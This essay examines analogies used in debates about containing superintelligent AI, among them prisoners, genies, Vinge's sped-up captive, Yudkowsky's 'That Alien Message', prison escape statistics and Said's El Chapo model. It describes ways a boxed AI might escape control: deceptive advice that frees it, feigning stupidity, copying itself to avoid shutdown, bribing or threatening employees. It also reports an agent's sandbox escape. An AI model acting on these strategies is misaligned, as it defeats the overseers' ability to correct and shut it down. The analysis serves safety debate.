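# Prisons, Genies and Other Analogies for Containing Superintelligent AI

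## What are these analogies, and how do they work as arguments?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but people have argued for decades about whether humans could control it, often by comparing it with more familiar cases. In a typical exchange, one person proposes locking the machine up by giving it no internet connection or robot arms and letting it communicate only through one guarded terminal. Another person compares the machine to a prisoner who is far cleverer than everyone on the prison staff and has nothing to do all day but study the building and the guards, and argues that few people would expect the prison to hold such an inmate.

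Both sides of this exchange still have defenders. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which argues for machines that share human values, considers safe confinement as the first objection to its case and replies that the idea has many complications. The think tank RAND has since revisited the question in a report on safeguards against a superintelligent agent. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on that report, welcomes the attempt to revive an approach that many people in AI safety had come to see as a dead end.

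### Containment and its vocabulary

Containment, or boxing, means limiting what an AI can reach or affect, whatever its goals are. The overseer sets and enforces the limits, and the overseen has to stay inside them. The gap is the difference in ability between the two. A channel is any route through which the overseen can receive information from the outside world or affect it, such as a network cable or a guard who listens.

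Bloom and Multicore's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes a boxed AI as one with no contact with the world beyond limited communication with a human liaison. Containment is difficult both because the overseer has to stop the AI from acting on the world directly and because the liaison has to resist any attempt by the AI to persuade them to let it out.

Closing every channel is possible, but it defeats the purpose of building the AI. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of computers under a dozen metres of concrete with nobody allowed near them, and calls such an AI "safe, but useless". Any containment that a developer would pay for leaves at least one channel open, and the dispute is about what a very capable AI could do with it.

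Limiting what an AI can do is also different from shaping what it wants, a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes in remarks published in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015). In the prison analogy, the first approach strengthens the walls, while the second tries to produce an inmate who would stay even if the door were open. Bostrom thinks the walls could be useful early in development but does not expect them to hold a superintelligence "even for a short time". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes an early proposal for limiting what machines can do. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", though he expected that humans would still feel humbled as a species.

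### From the prisoner to the machine

People use prisoners as an analogy for superintelligence because they have had no superintelligence to observe. As late as 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described superintelligence as still to come. Analogy can be legitimate even without direct observation. In some fields it may be the only support available for a hypothesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from archaeology. Moche clay pots from the Peruvian Andes have odd marks on their necks. Researchers can't ask the Moche what the marks meant, but they interpret them as signs of ownership because present-day Peruvian potters who share a kiln mark their pots in the same way.

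There are now some closer cases to reason from than prisons and genies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent got out of a sandbox, a walled-off environment for training. This was a real failure of containment, but reasoning from that agent to a superintelligence is still arguing by analogy.

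An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, called the source case, and draws a conclusion about another, called the target case. If B is the source, A is the target and C is the property at issue, the argument has three steps: B has C; A is like B in the relevant ways; so A has C. The steps of the reply about the prisoner are as follows.

1. A prisoner who is much cleverer than the guards will get out.
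2. A contained superintelligence is like that prisoner in the ways that matter to getting out.
3. So a contained superintelligence will get out.

The first step is a claim about prisons, so prison records are evidence for or against it. The argument depends mostly on the second step, because likenesses are easy to find. A University of Hong Kong page on analogy points out that a washing machine and a society both contain parts and produce waste, but very little follows about either. Counting similarities and subtracting differences isn't enough to judge an analogy either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid inferences by analogy, and any such rule would need to specify which similarities are relevant, which varies by subject.

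The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way of laying out an analogy that makes it easier to see whether a similarity is relevant. The source goes in one column and the target in another. Each row pairs similar properties, such as the inmate being cleverer than the guards and the AI being cleverer than its operators. Each column shows how the properties within one case are connected, and Hesse wanted these connections to be causal. In the prison column, the argument needs cleverness to be what gets the inmate out. If most escapes depend instead on a careless guard or outside help, the AI's cleverness is the wrong similarity to focus on, and it would be more useful to ask whether the AI has anything that corresponds to outside help.

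Some of the differences between prisoner and machine favour the overseer. Bloom and Multicore list among the proposed safeguards periodic resets of the AI's memory, which a warden cannot perform on an inmate, and a virtual world in which the AI would reveal bad intentions before it could act on them in the real one. Other differences favour the captive. A prisoner has to leave physically, whereas a program needs only to get a copy of itself out. Each of these is a disanalogy, a difference between source and target that could change the conclusion. Because some make containment easier and others make it harder, pointing out that an AI is not really a prisoner does not by itself show whether an AI would be easier or harder to contain.

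Another way to test the second step is to ask what general rule lies behind it. Aristotle described arguments that pass from one case to a general rule and from there to a new case. For example, war against its neighbours was bad for Thebes, so war against neighbours is bad, so Athens should not fight Thebes. Someone who hears about the brilliant prisoner probably supplies a rule in the same way, something like "a captive much abler than its guards always escapes". One very clever inmate who tried to escape and still served a full sentence would refute that rule. Changing "always" to "often" would avoid the counterexample, but the rule would then support a weaker conclusion.

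How strong an analogy's conclusion needs to be depends on what the speaker wants from it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, go round the sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants. Many people who argue by analogy likewise want only to get the listener to take an idea seriously. The prisoner analogy works well for this purpose as a reply to "we can keep it locked up", because it gives a reason to doubt that locking the AI up settles the matter. Showing that escape is likely, let alone certain, takes much more knowledge of both prisoners and superintelligent AI.

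### The main source cases

The simplest of these analogies compares the AI to a prisoner. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also compared humans to children when he asked people to imagine waking up in a prison that "a bunch of blind five-year-olds" had built, a line from The Guardian that Slashdot's *Can We Stop AI Outsmarting Humanity?* reproduces. The physicist Max Tegmark uses a longer version, which the study guide publisher SuperSummary quotes, to explain why an AI might try to break free. In his story, a disease has killed everyone over the age of five except you. A group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and given you the task of helping humanity flourish, and explaining to them what to do is frustratingly slow.

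Another version uses mice instead of children. Course questions from Roanoke College ask students to imagine being in a prison guarded by mice they can talk to, and then ask how they would feel about their captors and how they would try to escape. This is an intuition pump, a thought experiment designed to draw out a particular judgement.

Genies and similar figures come from folklore, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener was already using such fables to warn about automation in the 1960s. A Gresham College (2023) lecture draws the same lesson from King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch left him unable to eat or drink and turned his family to gold. The lesson is that it is very hard to write down a goal that contains everything common sense would have included. The genie is used in two separate arguments. Bostrom's genie in a bottle is a captive, much like the prisoner. In the three-wishes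 story, the genie is already out and at work, and the problem is how the request is worded.

The ants also appear in an argument about instructions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer wants to show that a superintelligence would have options no human could have dreamed of. No human can give a direct example of such an option, so Conitzer writes imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, but look on without much concern while a disease they have never studied wipes out the colonies. In another, they breed anteaters on vast farms for the satisfaction of killing them.

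| Source case | Overseer and overseen | Conclusion people use it to support |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner | Guards and a brilliant inmate | A captive cleverer than its guards will find a way out that they did not foresee |
| Genie | A wisher and a powerful servant | An agent can carry out the words of a request and defeat its purpose |
| Child overseer | Small children and an adult | Overseers who understand much less cannot build a reliable prison, and even a captive who means well has reason to leave it |
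| Animals | Mice and a human | Guards with far simpler minds are no match for their captive |
| Ants | Ants and humans | Orders in the overseer's own concepts leave out most of what a far greater mind could do, even if it obeys |

The same disanalogy can defeat one argument but not another, because the arguments have different conclusions. Conitzer concedes that ants could never have brought humans into their service, and that humans and ants both evolved whereas people make AI. Neither point matters much to Conitzer's question of what success would look like if someone had already achieved it. But these differences would matter a great deal if the ants were cited as evidence that containment must fail, because the people who build an AI also choose what surrounds it.

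### Six features on which the cases differ

These comparisons depend mostly on six features: the gap in ability between captive and overseer, the captive's speed of thought, its channels to the outside world, its motive, the number of copies, and how much the overseer relies on its work. Changing these features can make a conclusion that seemed obvious look doubtful.

The gap in intelligence between a guard and a clever inmate is much smaller than the gap between a child and an adult, which is much smaller than the gap between an ant and a human, though it is hard to say by how much. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) objects that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and according to Constantin it suggests perplexity, a score of how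 well a model predicts text, as the common measure. Perplexity can rank models against one another, but it would not put a guard, a five-year-old and an ant on the same scale. Still, an overseer may not need a single scale, since the practical question is whether a particular captive can defeat particular safeguards.

The writer Vernor Vinge based an argument on a captive who thinks much faster than its masters but no more deeply. The Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book reports that a transistor can switch a billion times a second, while a human synapse can fire at most 100 times, and that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. That would be a speed-up of about 12,000, whereas the switching rates differ by a factor of ten million. Nobody knows how many switchings go into one thought, so the hardware ratio is little help in estimating how long the guards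 would have to react.

The captives' channels to the outside world vary just as much. An ordinary prisoner has hands, visitors and a view of the guards' faces, while the AI in the opening exchange has one terminal. The genie of the three wishes can act on the whole world, so its misdeeds are poor evidence about whether confinement works. Narrow channels also limit how much a captive can help. In one of Conitzer's imagined memoirs, humans may give ants information but may not act for them. The humans can tell the ants where the food is but cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants die of a fungus.

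Most versions of the prisoner analogy assume that the captive wants to escape, so they cannot show that an AI would want to. The question about the mice, for example, is how the students would try to escape, which assumes they would try. In Tegmark's version, though, the adult wants to help the children and has a reason to leave the cell anyway, and in Conitzer's, the humans are loyal to the ants throughout.

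The prison analogy also normally has one prisoner, whereas a developer can run many copies of the same AI. The review in The Spectator describes "a civilization of immortal Einsteins" working in perfect harmony. Real prisons hold many people, but inmates have their own interests and sometimes inform on each other. Harmony among AI copies is a further assumption. Copies could also help the overseer, who might test one and discard it, or compare the answers of several.

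The prison analogy almost entirely leaves out the overseers' dependence on the captive. A prison can do without its inmates' ideas, so the staff lose little by keeping a door shut. Developers build an AI for the work it does, and they lose some of that work with every channel they close. Tegmark's kindergartners have the same problem, because they have locked up the one person who could help them. The British statistician I. J. Good described an extreme form of this dependence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He believed that human survival depended on the early construction of a machine far beyond any human intellect. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage usually drop that condition, as an article in Gizmodo points out. Good's condition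 is like a warden asking an inmate to design the lock. The quality of the lock depends on what the inmate wants, so the overseers have to get that right before they can rely on the walls.

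## What does imagining a much faster mind locked in a house show?

I. J. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing about nanotechnology, had a more cautious plan to confine a superhuman machine behind rules or physical barriers so that people could examine its results and use them safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, answered that such confinement was "intrinsically impractical" and supported this with a two-sentence thought experiment.

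In Vinge's thought experiment, you are confined to your house with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had "little doubt" that over some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

Vinge used the house to argue only against physical confinement. He objected to rules because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so developers would favour the more dangerous kind.

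In another version of the essay, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the captive just finds "a way to escape". The wording about advice is more useful for judging the argument because it specifies how the captive escapes. The masters free it themselves by following its advice. If the advice frees the captive only "incidentally", it may also do exactly what the masters wanted, so they could test it, find that it works and still miss the danger.

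### A million to one

A captive who thinks a million times faster than their captors has about 11.6 days to think during each second outside.

| Time outside | Time for the captive |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 3 weeks | 57,000 years |

If a master takes a day to check one page of advice, the captive has 2,700 years to prepare the next page. The thought experiment is persuasive mainly because even careful masters could not put as much thought into reading a message as the captive put into writing it.

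The same ratio makes conversation very slow for the captive. A master who takes ten seconds to reply keeps it waiting for almost four months. Ten years in the house are a little over five minutes outside, which is enough time for about thirty of these replies. A data link that carries a million bits per second delivers one bit per second by the captive's clock, and a webcam that takes thirty frames per second provides a new one every nine hours. Speed gives the captive more time to think about each piece of information but doesn't bring in any more.

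Thinking faster also doesn't speed up anything the masters have to build. If the captive advises them to construct a machine that takes six months to finish, it waits half a million years. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman, because it is only faster than a human one, and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Elsewhere in the essay he guessed that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. Three thousand years pass in about 26 hours outside, so by that estimate the captive would last about a day, not a few weeks. Masters who took months to approve anything would outlast it. But a program need not wear out as a person would, and its developers could start a fresh copy, so this limit may apply only to the human in the house.

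Unlike jailers, developers can also pause a program while they read its last answer, so their slowness gives it no extra time to think. It could still do a great deal of thinking before each answer, but the developers would decide how much. The drawback of pausing is that the machine does no work in the meantime.

### What the captive needs besides time

Vinge's conclusion depends on four premises as well as the difference in speed.

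1. The captive wants to get out.
2. It knows enough about its masters to predict what they will do with its advice.
3. It can turn thinking time into the knowledge it lacks, without doing experiments.
4. The masters act on its advice.

Like most versions of the prisoner analogy, Vinge's assumes that the captive wants to escape, here by making the captive "you". A captive that didn't want to escape could still be able to, and its masters would then be relying on its preferences to keep it in. Without this assumption, Vinge can still argue that the walls are not enough by themselves, but he can no longer predict that anyone will escape.

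A captive that knew nothing about its masters would have to learn by sending advice and seeing what they did with it. That takes outside time, and a clumsy attempt could alert the masters. Vinge doesn't describe the masters, so a reader probably pictures people. The captive then starts with a lifetime's knowledge of how people behave, an advantage the thought experiment never mentions.

The premise about experiments is harder to assess because it is true for some questions and false for others. Someone with a thousand years and a good memory could prove many theorems but could not work out by thought alone whether the masters had bolted the front door. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. The same doubt applies to the person in the house, because extra time helps only if a human mind could find the way out. If the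 captive does need experiments, it can progress only as fast as the outside world answers. Even thinking a million times faster, it might get only about thirty replies in ten years of its own time.

As for the last premise, masters who never act on the captive's advice are safe from it but gain nothing from it. They could instead act only on answers they can check without trusting the captive, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. Vinge's argument is much weaker against masters who do this than against masters who build whatever the captive designs. It would become stronger again if the captive could persuade them to relax the policy, or if competitors with laxer policies pulled ahead.

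### Humanity as the captive

Vinge gave no reason to think that a captive could learn what it needed through a narrow channel. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) tries to supply one. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by present standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Observers treat the changes as binary digits. The changes stop after a month and a half, when the observers have a grid of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

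The next grid comes ten years later, and more follow. Scientists look for equations that fit the data. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' theories predict the other 224. They eventually conclude that the grids are pictures of objects moving in a five-dimensional space. Thousands of years later, they recognise that some of the objects are creatures with tentacles, which are trying to teach them the word "rock".

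By then the scientists are fairly sure that their universe is a simulation running on the aliens' computer, and they decide that the aliens are not very bright. Humanity pretends to be stupid, studies alien psychology, and waits a million years for instructions on how to reply. Once the two sides are talking, the humans get out of the simulation and gain power over the aliens' world in three alien days, or half a billion years for the humans. The ratio is about 60 billion to one, 60,000 times Vinge's, so one second for the aliens is about 1,900 years for the humans.

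For most of the story, the humans seem to be receiving a message from a superior power. It becomes clear only near the end that they are in the position of a boxed AI and that the aliens are its developers. People who think about AI boxes usually imagine themselves as the guard and ask how a machine could fool them. Yudkowsky's readers take the captives' side before they know that anyone is captive, and from that side the guards seem slow and careless and secrecy seems like common sense. Vinge had also put the reader in the captive's position, but he announced it in his first sentence.

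This reversal is a good reason to distrust a guard's feeling of safety, because the aliens feel safe too. It is much weaker evidence that a captive would succeed, since Yudkowsky decides what the aliens fail to notice.

The story is also about learning, and Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but repeated halving narrows them quickly. Thirty perfectly informative bits can pick out one hypothesis from a billion, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The first grid alone has more than four million bits.

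Yudkowsky's standard for perfect learning is Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and adjusts the weights as evidence arrives. It would take infinite computing power. Yudkowsky claims only that the humans in the story are still far below this standard, not that any real mind could match it. His next claim started the longest argument about the story. He says that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite.

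### Three frames of an apple

In *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal set out to show that the claim behind the title is wrong or at least misleading. titotal grants that a few video frames would reveal a lot. From two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, an AI could guess that it was seeing a solid three-dimensional object, and a third would introduce the idea of acceleration. After that, each frame quickly adds less, and frame 21 contains almost nothing new. More pixels don't help either if they show nothing relevant, as with an excellent camera in a pitch-black room.

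The apple is also poor evidence for Newton's theory of gravity, which preceded Einstein's and is simpler. Newton held that any two masses attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a very small constant. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is less than three trillionths of a newton, several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. (titotal's figure is less than a tenth of that because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't weaken the argument.)

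The camera would show two apples falling side by side and not moving towards each other, which would look like evidence against Newton to a viewer who didn't know about the Earth. The AI could equally well explain the fall by an enormous unseen mass below the frame, a ground that pulls on things, or a camera in an accelerating spaceship. Physicists separated such explanations by building equipment to isolate one variable at a time. To choose Einstein's theory over Newton's, they needed measurements such as the bending of starlight near the sun by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree. At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that the apple and the grass in its pictures are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory.

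Defenders of the passage reply that Yudkowsky said only that the AI would be considering general relativity. Newton's theory and general relativity predict practically the same fall, so the frames are not evidence for one over the other. A mind that knew the mathematics of curved space thoroughly might not find Einstein's equations much more complicated than Newton's. The laws might fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. But a hypothesis that explains the images also has to describe the camera, the light and the planet, which takes far more space than the laws do.

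titotal allows for the weaker reading, on which the AI merely thinks of the equations, and answers that what matters is whether it could use the knowledge to achieve anything. This seems right where containment is concerned. A captive with a million theories of the outside world, one of which is correct, can't act on the correct one until it can tell which it is.

Two puzzles on the forum LessWrong tested a small part of the story on human solvers. The organiser gave readers two weeks to explain a binary file from an imaginary alien source, and according to *Alien Message Contest Solution* they did it in two days. The organiser took this as evidence for the power of intelligence, but also thought the puzzle was too easy, because the file used a standard number format and recorded everything the program that generated it had done. Real observations are usually a few measurements from a much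 larger system. For the follow-up, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, the organiser wrote a program of similar length and expected nobody to solve the puzzle.

The organiser also said that a cryptographic random number generator would make such a puzzle nearly impossible. That is a problem for arguments that rely on counting bits. The generator can be a short program, and a long enough sample of its output may contain all the information needed to identify it, but searching for that program could take far too long on any real computer.

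Someone may also find the structure in a message without learning what it means. Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded 'Alien' Signal From Mars* describes a simulated alien message that an artist composed and a European spacecraft transmitted from Mars. A father and daughter decoded it after about a year, but people were still debating what it meant.

### From apples to guards

A captive needs to know what its guards believe, check and want, and has little use for general relativity. Facts about the guards are much harder to derive from first principles than physics is, because they depend on accidents of evolution and history, while physical laws are the same everywhere. titotal made this point in the comments on *That Alien Message – The Animation*, Writer's (2024) animated version of the story. The humans in the animation infer how their captors reproduce, and titotal replied that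 nobody could work this out from a video of the creatures touching a rock.

The story is probably wrong about how much a captive could deduce from almost nothing, but a real AI can get the same knowledge from its training. titotal concedes that no real system would be anywhere near as short of data as the one in the apple example. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a model has already absorbed a great deal about people before anyone confines it. An overseer who wanted to rely on the captive's ignorance would have to withhold most of the knowledge that makes it useful.

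titotal had two further objections. The humans in the story have a whole universe in which to compute and experiment, whereas an AI has only the hardware its developers give it, and humanity as a whole would have more computing power until the AI had already taken over part of the world. This makes the centuries of research in the story a misleading picture of what an AI could do in secret. It is less reassuring about escape, because a captive has to outthink only the people and programs watching its own channels, and not humanity as a whole.

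The other objection is that the aliens have never met anything like humanity, while developers will have seen many weaker AIs first, some of which will have misbehaved. In titotal's version, the aliens open with a threat, telling Earth that the last people they contacted caused deaths and that they are now watching every move. The sandbox escape at OpenAI gives this objection some support, because it is the sort of early warning that Yudkowsky's aliens never get. Such warnings help only if later systems fail in ways that the earlier failures taught people to look for.

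Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the same discussion that the story is a poor analogy for AI risk. He still considered it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump" for why very superhuman AIs with the wrong goals would threaten humanity's existence if people took no other serious countermeasures. The story can fail as an analogy because it doesn't resemble the way people actually build and watch AI systems, and still work as an intuition pump if it helps readers imagine being on the losing side of a very large gap. Another commenter, mako yass, thought that nobody should reason by picking the story that best matches the present case. On this view, stories are for testing a general model of how things work, and differences from the present case are no reason to discard one.

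One critic objects that Yudkowsky's aliens share nothing with their captives, whereas an AI learns from human language and ideas. The critic thinks a closer comparison is a sped-up John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician famous for his quickness, in a box in a world of ordinary humans. Even an army of von Neumanns, the critic argues, would see people as like themselves and would not try to kill everyone. Yudkowsky accepts that an alien could learn a great deal about people from human text, but he denies that training a system to predict the text makes the system human, just as playing a part doesn't turn an actress into the character.

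Drexler, whose plan Vinge had set out to refute, later argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) that people should now use real AI systems to rethink their models. In the early debates, they had to extrapolate from human thinking because the AI of the time was so rudimentary. Von Neumann in a box and Vinge's captive, who closely resemble each other, are both still extrapolations from a human. Von Neumann would understand his guards far better than Yudkowsky's humans understood the aliens, which makes escape easier. He might also want to leave without wishing anyone harm, as most people would if they woke up in a locked house.

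## What do real prisons tell us about holding a capable captive?

Vinge and Yudkowsky could decide whether their imagined captives escaped, but many governments publish how often real prisoners do. These figures are relevant to the first step of the prisoner analogy, that a prisoner much cleverer than the guards will get out. They can't test it directly, because prison services don't report how clever their escapees were. But they do give a base rate (how often an outcome occurs across all comparable cases) and a fair idea of what goes wrong when a prison fails.

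### How prisoners get out

Escapes are rare. Across 46 prison administrations, the median in 2024 was 2.4 per 10,000 inmates (Council of Europe, 2026). American figures are harder to interpret. *Frequency and Characteristics of Prison Escapes in the United States* (Culp, 2005) estimates that about 1.4 per cent of US prisoners, or 140 per 10,000, escaped each year from 1988 to 1998, while a 2022 Time article put the figure at 0.1 per cent. The escape rate was already falling in Culp's period, but the two estimates probably also count different things. Some state agencies don't distinguish a breakout from a prisoner's failure to return from a work programme (KGUN 9, *How common are prison escapes in the US*). Slate's *How Often Do Prisoners Escape* (2001) reports 14,305 escapes from state prisons in 1993, almost 2 per cent of the prisoners, but adds that the vast majority of escapees walk away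 from community facilities with minimal supervision.

The figures for England and Wales are more useful because officials there sort departures by what the prisoner had to overcome. The table combines counts from the prison and probation service (HMPPS, 2026) with definitions from the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026).

| Way out | What it means | Number, year to March 2026 |
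|---|---|---|
| Escape from a closed prison | The prisoner breaches the secure perimeter | 0 |
| Escape from an escort | The prisoner gets away from staff on a journey, or at a court or hospital | 14 |
| Abscond | The prisoner leaves an open prison, with no barrier to overcome | 78 |
| Failure to return | The prisoner is not back by midnight at the end of a permitted absence | 51 |
| Release in error | Staff let the prisoner go by mistake | 192 |

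Nobody broke out of a closed prison that year, and no year since 2005 has had more than four such escapes. Private contractors made 589,420 escorted journeys, and 11 prisoners escaped, or about one per 54,000 journeys. The risk on each journey was tiny, but there were so many journeys that it still led to several escapes.

Staff mistakenly freed almost fourteen times as many prisoners as escaped, for reasons such as a misplaced warrant or a miscalculated sentence. If a prisoner gets out early through a trick, such as impersonating another inmate, officials count it as an escape, but only if they notice the trick. There is no reason to think that many of the 192 prisoners freed by mistake fooled anybody. Still, escape figures are less reliable as evidence about very clever captives, because officials are less likely to detect and count a better deception.

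Where prison services publish escapes by security level, most are walkaways. McKendy, Biro and colleagues (2023), in *Escapes from Federal Custody, 2017-2018 to 2020-2021*, examined all 56 escapes from Canadian federal prisons over four years. Fifty were from minimum security, which has few perimeter barriers, three from medium and three from maximum. The Correctional Service of Canada's *Escapes from Federal Custody* (2025) counts 25 more in the next three years, and a later brief from the Correctional Service of Canada adds 19 in 2024–25. That makes exactly 100 in eight years, 91 of them by minimum-security prisoners. The South Carolina Department of Corrections lists 1,038 escapes between 1990 and 2025, of which 851 come under minimum security and 54 under maximum. (It counts anyone who runs from an outside work detail as minimum security, whichever prison they came from.)

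These figures are shares of all escapes, not escape rates, because they don't account for how many people each kind of prison holds. Still, prison services generally choose people for open conditions partly because they don't expect them to run. If that group supplies most of the escapes anyway, fences and locks probably prevent many escapes from closed prisons. In 45 per cent of the cases that McKendy and colleagues studied, Canadian officials had also overruled their own risk assessment and placed the prisoner at a lower security level than the assessment indicated.

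None of these figures measures how often escape attempts succeed. Most inmates may never try to escape, and McKendy and colleagues left out attempts that failed to get past the boundary. The escapes they studied were often unplanned reactions to bad news, such as a transfer or a death in the family, whereas the analogy assumes a captive who plans patiently.

The closest match to a capable captive in the British figures is probably Category A, prisoners so dangerous that, in the official definition, "the aim must be to make escape impossible". Two of them have escaped in 29 years. That is a strong record, but officials assign prisoners to this category for the harm they could do outside, not for their ingenuity.

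### Corrupt staff and careless staff

Escapes with the knowing help of staff seem to be very rare, but the official counts above have no separate category for them, so their exact share can't be calculated from these figures. Jeff Mellow, a criminal justice professor, told Time that such escapes were "super rare" after Vicky White, a senior officer at an Alabama jail, walked a murder suspect out of the building in 2022 by pretending he was due in court. Time found one fairly recent precedent, the 2015 escape of two convicted killers from a prison in upstate New York with equipment smuggled in by an employee, Joyce Mitchell. In both cases the employee was romantically involved with a prisoner. The Canadian researchers describe help from fellow inmates and from drivers waiting outside, but mention none from staff.

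Mistakes by staff are much more common. In May 2025, ten men cut their way out of a New Orleans jail with electric hair trimmers while the employee assigned to watch the cameras was away getting food. The jail had about 60 per cent of the staff it needed, and the sheriff said locks were defective. In *Staffing shortages, old facilities, and ‘nothing to lose’*, several experts told Sottile that human error linked to short staffing was the most consistent factor in escapes. One, a former warden, described inmates who watch for lapses for months before using one. The researcher Bryce Peterson added that help from friends and family outside is much more common than help from staff.

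Cleverness is seldom the main recorded cause of prison escapes. In Hesse's terms, the causal connections in the prison column mostly link escape to open conditions, tired or careless staff, and friends outside. A clever captive could still exploit all of these better than an ordinary one, especially with patience. But an overseer who wanted to learn from prisons would start with routine procedures and guard against exotic escape plans later.

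### The El Chapo model

Escape rates don't count prisoners who stay in their cells and give orders. In *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, Said (2023) uses such prisoners to answer the question of how software trapped in a computer could do much damage. The mobster Lucky Luciano controlled New York's harbour from prison. Joaquín Guzmán, the Mexican drug lord known as El Chapo, kept leading the Sinaloa cartel through surrogates while he was in prison. He also bribed "nearly everyone" there so that he could eventually escape, and ordered the murder of a guard who got in the way.

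Said then imagines companies that hand their finances, business decisions and some of their physical security to AI systems because this raises their share price. One system needs a worker's help to copy itself so that nobody can shut it down. It bribes or threatens one employee and uses that person to gain a hold over others.

Said doesn't claim to know how likely this is, but calls El Chapo an existence proof. One case is enough to refute the view that walls stop a captive from acting through other people. It shows much less about how a new captive would gain such influence. El Chapo arrived in prison with money, an organisation and a reputation for violence, and the AI in Said's scenario has its equivalents because the company gave it control of the accounts and the security system. An AI with only a terminal would have to start by persuading people.

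British prisons offer some support for the distinction between holding a prisoner and closing the prisoner's channels to the outside. In the same year that nobody broke out of a closed prison, HMPPS recorded 11,916 finds of mobile phones and 26,630 finds of drugs, and those counts exclude anything staff missed. Preventing escapes is a prison's main job, but it would be a poor measure of success with an AI, which can do most of what it wants by sending and receiving information.

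Said also thought the prison that held Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán was far stricter than developers' controls on access to AI in 2023. Guzmán could talk to only a few outsiders, whereas anyone on the internet could talk to an AI. Inmates could not read the internet, but AIs had already read most of it. Guzmán also could not be copied, whereas some developers were publishing their models' weights, the numbers that a model's behaviour depends on, so that anyone could copy, modify and run the models.

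Said then remarks that a maximum-security prison in Colorado now holds El Chapo, which counts against a fatalistic reading of the model. He is presumably no less cunning in Colorado than he was in Mexico, so cunning alone can't explain his escapes there. The prison changed, as did the money he could reach and the people he could bribe or frighten. The comparison isn't clean, because the move also took him out of the country where his organisation was strongest. But it suggests that a captive who defeats one set of safeguards won't necessarily defeat a stricter one, at least when the captive is human.

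Said concludes that a powerful AI needs security at least as strong as the Colorado prison's. But the US government can isolate Guzmán so thoroughly, whatever one thinks of the ethics, because it doesn't want any work from him.

### Captives whose work the captor wants

The Soviet Union wanted its prisoners' work. From the 1930s to the 1950s, the secret police kept arrested scientists and engineers in prison laboratories known as sharashkas, where they designed aircraft, rocket engines and communications equipment. The police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and accused him of sabotage, among other things. They then put him in charge of a team of prisoners who designed a bomber, later called the Tu-2. The team included Sergei Korolev, who would later lead the Soviet effort to put the first human in space.

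The guards could watch the engineers but couldn't judge their work. Their superiors could order a test flight, which is a good check of a bomber's speed and stability but is less likely to reveal a part that will fail after a few hundred hours. Much of the security therefore depended on what the engineers stood to gain or lose. A sharashka had far better food and warmth than a labour camp, and the police could send an uncooperative prisoner back to the camps. Success could bring freedom, as it did for Tupolev in 1941, a few months after the bomber first flew.

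Alexander Solzhenitsyn based his novel *In the First Circle* on the sharashka near Moscow where he worked in the late 1940s. In the novel, an engineer named Sologdin works out how to build a telephone scrambler that the authorities badly want. He burns the drawings and then bargains with the colonel in charge, whose position depends on the project. The scene is fiction, but it shows that walls and guards don't stop a prisoner from gaining leverage over a captor who needs something only the prisoner can supply.

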